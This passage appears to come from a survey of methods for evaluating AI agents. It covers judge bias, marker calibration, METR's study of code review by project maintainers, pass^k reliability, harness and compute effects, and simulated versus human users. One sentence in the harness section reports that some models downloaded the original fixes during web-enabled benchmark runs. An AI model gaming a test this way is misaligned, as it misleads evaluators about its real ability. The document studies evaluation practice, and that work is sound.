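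You et al. compared five judging agents on three benchmarks and found uneven gains over ordinary model judges. In most of these benchmarks, the judge picks which of two answers people would prefer, and the text of the answers may be enough to decide. A judging agent is worth its extra cost when success depends on something outside the text, such as a saved file. It should inspect a copy of the environment, because opening and saving a document could change the evidence.

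A program can check some tasks without a model judge. *PAUSE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests personal assistants in a simulated health service. A program checks the shopping tasks, because it can read their results from the system's state, and a model judges the more open-ended tasks. The same division would suit most user-defined suites.

Model judges also have biases. Dev and colleagues list order effects, in which the verdict depends on which answer comes first, and a preference for the judge model's own work. An owner can detect order effects by showing the judge every pair in both orders, and can record a tie when the verdict changes. Using a judge from a company that made neither agent helps with the preference for its own work. People can have order effects too, as Arena found when voters favored the model on the left.

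### Markers whose criteria change

Graders often discover what matters to them only after seeing some of the work. Dubois and colleagues began by asking generally whether their test had worked, and reading the transcripts led them to ask about refusals. Transluce has built this process into Docent, which helps people turn a vague idea such as "cheating" into a detailed procedure that a model judge can follow.

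The research office freezes its rubric before a comparison because of changes like these. Suppose it skips that step and marks 36 drafts from one agent and then 36 from another. In each set, nine drafts are fine except that they don't date their figures. Between the sets, the marker sees a councillor quote an old figure and decides to fail any draft without a date. The second agent loses nine passes, or 25 percentage points, for a fault the first agent made just as often.

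Shuffling the two agents' drafts would spread the change in the marker's standard evenly between them. So would marking the two drafts for each task one after the other, if the marker varies which agent comes first. Neither method corrects the scores, because the marker would still judge some drafts more strictly than others. The office would still have to recheck the drafts it had already accepted, or save the new rule for the next version of the suite.

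### Blinding, double marking and adjudication

Blinding, or hiding which agent produced the work, fails if markers recognize an agent's style. To check, the office can ask markers to guess which of the two agents wrote each draft. The blinding worked if they are right about half the time, but if they are right 80% of the time, the office should interpret small differences between the agents with caution.

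Calibration makes different markers apply the rubric in the same way. The office's two colleagues calibrated their marking by comparing their marks on the dry-run drafts. The office can include a few of those drafts in later marking, unannounced, to check whether anyone has become stricter or more lenient. UK AISI gives similar advice for checking scanners. One person can check an objective question, such as whether some code is valid, but a subjective question may need several people.

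In double marking, two people mark each run separately, and a third decides the cases where they disagree, which is called adjudication. Suppose each person marks 10% of runs wrongly, and their mistakes are independent. The first two are both wrong on 1% of runs and disagree on 18%. The third person gets a tenth of those disagreements wrong, so the final error rate is 1% + 1.8% = 2.8%.

For the office's 72 drafts, this means about 157 markings and 39 hours of work instead of 18. Most small teams would do better to double-mark a random fifth of the drafts, plus any that the first marker found difficult. They should calculate agreement before anyone discusses the results, and only from the random fifth, because adding the difficult drafts would make it look too low.

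Adding markers does not help with mistakes that everyone makes for the same reason. If a replay doesn't show that the agent deleted an old message, three people can watch it and all pass the run. An adjudicator should therefore check the files, accounts and commands directly, as well as reading the markers' comments.

### Checking a model judge against people

A team with hundreds of runs can have a model mark all of them and a person mark a random sample. The team then uses the difference between their pass rates on the sample to correct the model's overall pass rate. For example, if the model passes 70% of all runs, but its pass rate on the sample is 10 points higher than the person's, the corrected pass rate is 60%.

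How much this helps depends on how often the model and the person agree. Suppose there are 200 drafts on different tasks, the person marks 40 of them, and the true pass rate is 60%. The standard error from the person's marks alone is about 7.7 points. Adding a model that agrees with the person on 80% of drafts reduces it only to about 7.2. If they agree on 95%, it falls to about 4.7, as precise as having the person mark more than 100 drafts.

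A model judge with about the same agreement as GPT-4o's best result on BrowserArena would save very little human marking. It could still help find drafts that a person should look at first. When comparing two agents, the person needs to mark a random sample from each, because the model may score one agent too high and the other too low.

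## Controlled comparisons: two gradings of the same work, and repeated runs

Comparisons between fixed benchmarks and user-defined suites usually change the tasks, the grader and the harness together. Some researchers have instead changed one thing at a time, by grading the same work twice, repeating the same task, or replacing only the harness, the computer or the person talking to the agent.

### Automatic tests and human review of the same code

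METR's *Research Update* (2025) was an early comparison of this kind. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects. The tasks had taken the original programmers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent's code passed all of the programmers' tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions, including four that had passed the tests, and judged that the projects could not accept any of them without substantial further work.

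All four submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't work properly despite passing. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, about a third of the time the original work took, so an agent could save time even when its code was unacceptable as submitted. But the sample is very small, and even if half of all passing submissions were acceptable, four chosen at random would all be unacceptable about 6% of the time. The reviewers also didn't work on the projects.

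A larger study by METR (2026) addressed both weaknesses. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five models from 2024 and 2025. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

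The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. They judged these patches to be 90% of the way to acceptable on average, so many of their objections were probably minor.

About 56% of the models' attempts passed the tests, but the maintainers would have accepted only about 21%. The maintainers accepted 68% of human patches, so METR divided the models' acceptance rate by 68% to allow for the maintainers' strictness. This reduced the gap between the two gradings from 35 percentage points to 24. With only 47 human patches in the sample, the true acceptance rate for human patches could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 17 and 30 points. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones.

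Some rejected patches didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. These differences could change a ranking. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found GPT-5's code quality much weaker.

The agents had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their code after feedback, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The gap may also be smaller for newer models.

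The tests seldom rejected good work in this sample. The 31 failed patches covered 27 tasks, and the maintainers judged a failed patch valid on only one task. OpenAI found overly strict tests much more often among tasks that its model had trouble with. METR's 31 patches weren't a random sample, so they don't establish how common the problem is.

METR's results count against any suite, public or private, that relies on tests alone. They also show a weakness of human review, which user-defined suites use more often. If reviewers see only agents' work, the suite's owner can't tell that the same reviewers would reject a third of acceptable human work.

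In customer service, users and an automatic grader each passed work that the other failed. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played the customers in τ-bench's 165 tasks and then rated the result. The benchmark's program graded the same conversations by checking the final state of the database. Users rated as successful 67% of the conversations that the program passed and 70.6% of those that it failed, so the program's grade did not predict the user's.

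Faulty tasks in τ-bench probably explain some of this. Customers may also be delighted with a refund that breaks the company's rules, or count a correct refusal as a failure. A company testing a customer-service agent needs both gradings, because customers can't see whether the agent followed the rules and the database doesn't record whether they were satisfied.

### Success in every run

Someone who hands over a recurring job may need the agent to succeed every time. Researchers measure this with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of a task. If each run succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent,

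pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds in 80% of runs will succeed in all of five runs only 33% of the time (0.8⁵), and in all of ten 11% of the time.

For a whole suite, testers calculate pass^k for each task and then take the average. Agents with the same average score can therefore have very different results:

| Agent | Average score | Succeeds in all five runs | Succeeds in at least one of five |
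|---|---|---|---|
| Always completes 8 of 10 tasks and never the other 2 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Always completes half the tasks and has a 60% chance on the rest | 80% | 54% | 99% |
| Has an 80% chance on every task | 80% | 33% | Nearly 100% |

The first agent is the easiest to work with, because the owner can give it eight jobs and keep the other two. The third may be more useful to someone who can easily check results and run it again after a failure.

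Testers need more than k runs to estimate pass^k well. Suppose an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs and testers want to estimate pass^5. Of the 252 ways to choose five of those runs, 56 contain only successes, so the estimate is 22%. Raising the observed 80% to the fifth power gives 33%. This method tends to overestimate because lucky results raise the fifth power more than unlucky ones lower it.

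In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models five times on each task. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, after excluding 24 with known errors. Results varied between runs even though they set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it. They attribute the variation to causes such as server load and tiny rounding differences.

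Their measure of consistency is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs have the same outcome, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. (The researchers corrected this formula after readers found a mistake in an earlier version of the paper.) An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so the measure is useful only beside a success rate. It is also generous when there are few runs. An agent with an 80% chance on every task would average 0.49 over five runs, compared with 0.36 over an unlimited number.

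Even so, consistency was low for every model, and newer models weren't reliably better. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order.

Rabanser and colleagues also rewrote each request in the style of a hurried user, with typos and missing words. Success on GAIA fell noticeably for several models, although most of the leading ones still performed well on τ-bench. User-defined suites and fixed benchmarks usually test only one wording of each request, so both can miss this weakness. Most models recovered well when the researchers made tools fail at random.

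Long tasks can vary even more. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on real business software and restores the same starting state before every run. It reports that one model's score on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679. Tasks that involved several applications varied most, probably because an early mistake affects everything after it. A user who watches only one run of such a task could easily misjudge the agent.

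A large benchmark averages out much, but not all, of this variation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analyzed 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that an agent's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the testers reported. Detecting a true improvement of 2 points takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark, and detecting 1 point takes about 36, according to a power analysis cited in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026). Chance makes single-run scores less reliable on both kinds of suite, though repeating twelve tasks takes far fewer resources than repeating 500.

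### Changing only the harness

A gap between two harnesses means little unless it is larger than the gap between two runs of the same harness. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, made this comparison with seven models and three harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent) on 45 of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Typically, repeating a run changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, switching the harness also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%.

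They then ran four of the models on 445 other tasks. In eight of twelve comparisons, the results ruled out a difference of more than 5 points between two harnesses. A single run can mislead. One model's scores in the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other in its first run, but in the second, two of those scores differed by a statistically significant 3.4 points. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

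There were exceptions. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses with one Qwen model, apparently because it doesn't prompt the model to continue when a reply reaches the length limit. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks but less than 2 points above it on the larger set. The choice of harness also affected cost, by a factor of three to four for one model.

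*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) also found small effects when it ran three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in outcomes, and the harness explained 0.3%. These shares seem small because each outcome is a single pass or failure, which depends mostly on the task and on chance. If about half of the runs succeeded, a model's success rate would typically differ from the average by about 8 percentage points, and a harness's by about 3.

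Other studies report larger gaps. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. In ShellBench, harnesses mattered about as much as models among the leading agents, and chance is an unlikely explanation given about nine attempts per task. But a poor connection between a harness and a benchmark can also create a gap. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

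A better harness may mainly help a model reach its best result more often. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared three models in three harness settings, and the models ranked in the same order in each. Each model's best result from three runs was almost the same in every setting, but its average across the runs varied more, especially for Kimi K2.7 Code.

Choosing a strong model doesn't necessarily remove the problem. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. The harness made less difference to stronger models than to weaker ones on a lenient measure of success, but not on the share of tasks that earned full credit, which may be the measure a buyer needs.

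These findings count against public leaderboards that mix harnesses and credit the whole score to the model. A user-defined suite that tests the complete product avoids that mistake, but its results can go out of date quickly. Liu and Han note that popular harnesses get more than two updates a day.

### Computing power and changing websites

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six different computing resource settings. The model scored 6 points higher with no resource limits than with the strictest ones.

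There were two causes. Under the strictest limits, the system stopped any run that briefly used too much memory, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Tripling the allowance cut this to 2.1% but had no clear effect on the score, because most of those runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, extra memory let the agent use approaches that had been impossible. In one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing many software packages, which uses up all the memory under a strict limit, while others write the mathematics themselves and can succeed with less.

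The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.5 points. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, though it didn't measure this carefully. It recommends being skeptical of leads under 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set the time, processor and memory limits in version 4.0.

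Differences in computing resources are mainly a problem for fixed benchmarks, because many teams run them on different machines and then compare scores. The owner of a private suite can run both agents on the same computer. If the agents will work on a small office laptop, testing them there is also more informative than testing them on a powerful server.

Changes to websites and software can alter a test even when its tasks stay the same. Buchanan, Linderman and Re's *Benchmarks as Software* reports an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 that found defects in 28 of 89 tasks. Changes to outside software after release were one source of such defects. Repairing the tasks raised scores by up to 12 points, but the 19 agents stayed in nearly the same order.

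Testers can avoid such changes by cutting off internet access, but when Liu and Han did this, they had to drop eight of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks because grading them required a public web service. Working offline also kept models from downloading the original fix, as the DeepSeek and Qwen models had done in 71% of their attempts in early runs with web access.

Users who test agents on live websites can allow for such changes by running the old agent again alongside the new one.

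### Real and simulated users

Many fixed benchmarks use a language model to play the user because hiring people for every test would be slow and expensive. Zhou and colleagues compared 451 human participants with 31 simulated users on the same τ-bench tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

Most general-purpose models made the test easier. They tended to give all the details at once and stay polite when the agent made mistakes. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Four models trained specifically to imitate people lowered the agent's success rate instead, but the researchers attribute this to trouble following the role-play instructions. In a small trial, telling a model to act more like the human participants made its behavior more human in some ways but reduced its overall similarity to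 people.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the user, which moved the success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. They also had people in four countries attempt 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, chosen so that the success rate with a simulated user averaged 50%.

The agent's success rate was 50.6% with US participants who spoke Standard American English, almost the same as in the simulation, but only 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. An average success rate from a simulation can therefore be accurate for one group of users and much too high for another.

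The match for the first group also hides the fact that success rates with the simulated user were too low on some tasks and too high on others. Across all US participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with the simulated user, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated runs. Part of the gap between 0% and 30.8% is probably chance, since an agent that fails five times may still succeed on the sixth.

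Simulated users can also lead developers to fix the wrong thing. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users but 24.5% of those with people, whose misunderstandings were a more common cause. A developer who saw only the simulations might never learn that the agent needs to handle confused customers better.

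Researchers can at least check whether a simulated user follows its instructions. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores the simulated user separately from the agent and checks for problems such as revealing information too early, inventing facts or ending the conversation too soon. Passing these checks doesn't show that a simulated user behaves like a real customer.

These results are mainly evidence against fixed benchmarks with simulated users. But the 11-point gap between the two groups of US speakers also matters for user-defined suites, because the result of one employee's test may not apply to colleagues who write differently. Zhou and colleagues suggest that benchmark makers compare agents broadly with simulated users, then repeat a smaller, varied set of tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds.

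### What others can check when tasks are private or live

Publishing a benchmark doesn't guarantee that others can repeat its results. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models in the original τ-bench paper, but Anthropic had retired it. Private and live tests have further limits, though outsiders can still check a good deal:

| What an outsider can do | Public fixed benchmark | Private suite | Live test |
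|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the procedure | Yes | Yes, with their own tasks | Yes, but conditions may have changed |
| Read the logs | If the testers publish them | After the owner removes private data, or under a confidentiality agreement | After the testers remove private data |
| Mark the work again | If the testers saved it | With the owner's permission | If the testers saved the work and the final state of the accounts |
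| Get a similar score | Yes, while the model is available | Only with access to the tasks | Often not |

A useful description of the procedure covers how the owner chose the tasks, what help people could give the agent, when each run had to stop and how the markers worked. Another office could then use the procedure on its own jobs. If that office prefers the same agent, that suggests the finding applies beyond one office, even though the scores come from different tasks.

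Liu and Han's release is a good example of how to publish logs. They published the results of individual attempts from their first round of runs, the scripts that turn those results into figures, and the configuration files with passwords removed. Readers can therefore check the calculations without paying for new runs. Liu and Han also promised the trajectories, although for Claude Code these contain only the tool calls and their results.

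The owner of a private suite could publish a similar table of the marks on each rubric item, with the tasks numbered instead of named. Outsiders could recalculate the averages and see how much repeated runs varied. They couldn't tell from the table whether the tasks were sensible or the marks correct, so the owner could let an independent person inspect a random sample of the files and mark that work again.

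The owner can also prove that nobody changed the tasks or rubrics after seeing the results. Before the first run, they can publish a cryptographic hash of the files, a short code that changes if anyone edits even one character. An auditor who later receives the files can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one.

Small differences between runs of the same suite are normal. If 13% of outcomes change between identical runs, as in Liu and Han's study, the results of one or two tasks in a suite of twelve will typically change. An office that gets nine acceptable drafts in October and eight in a rerun has no reason to think the agent has become worse.
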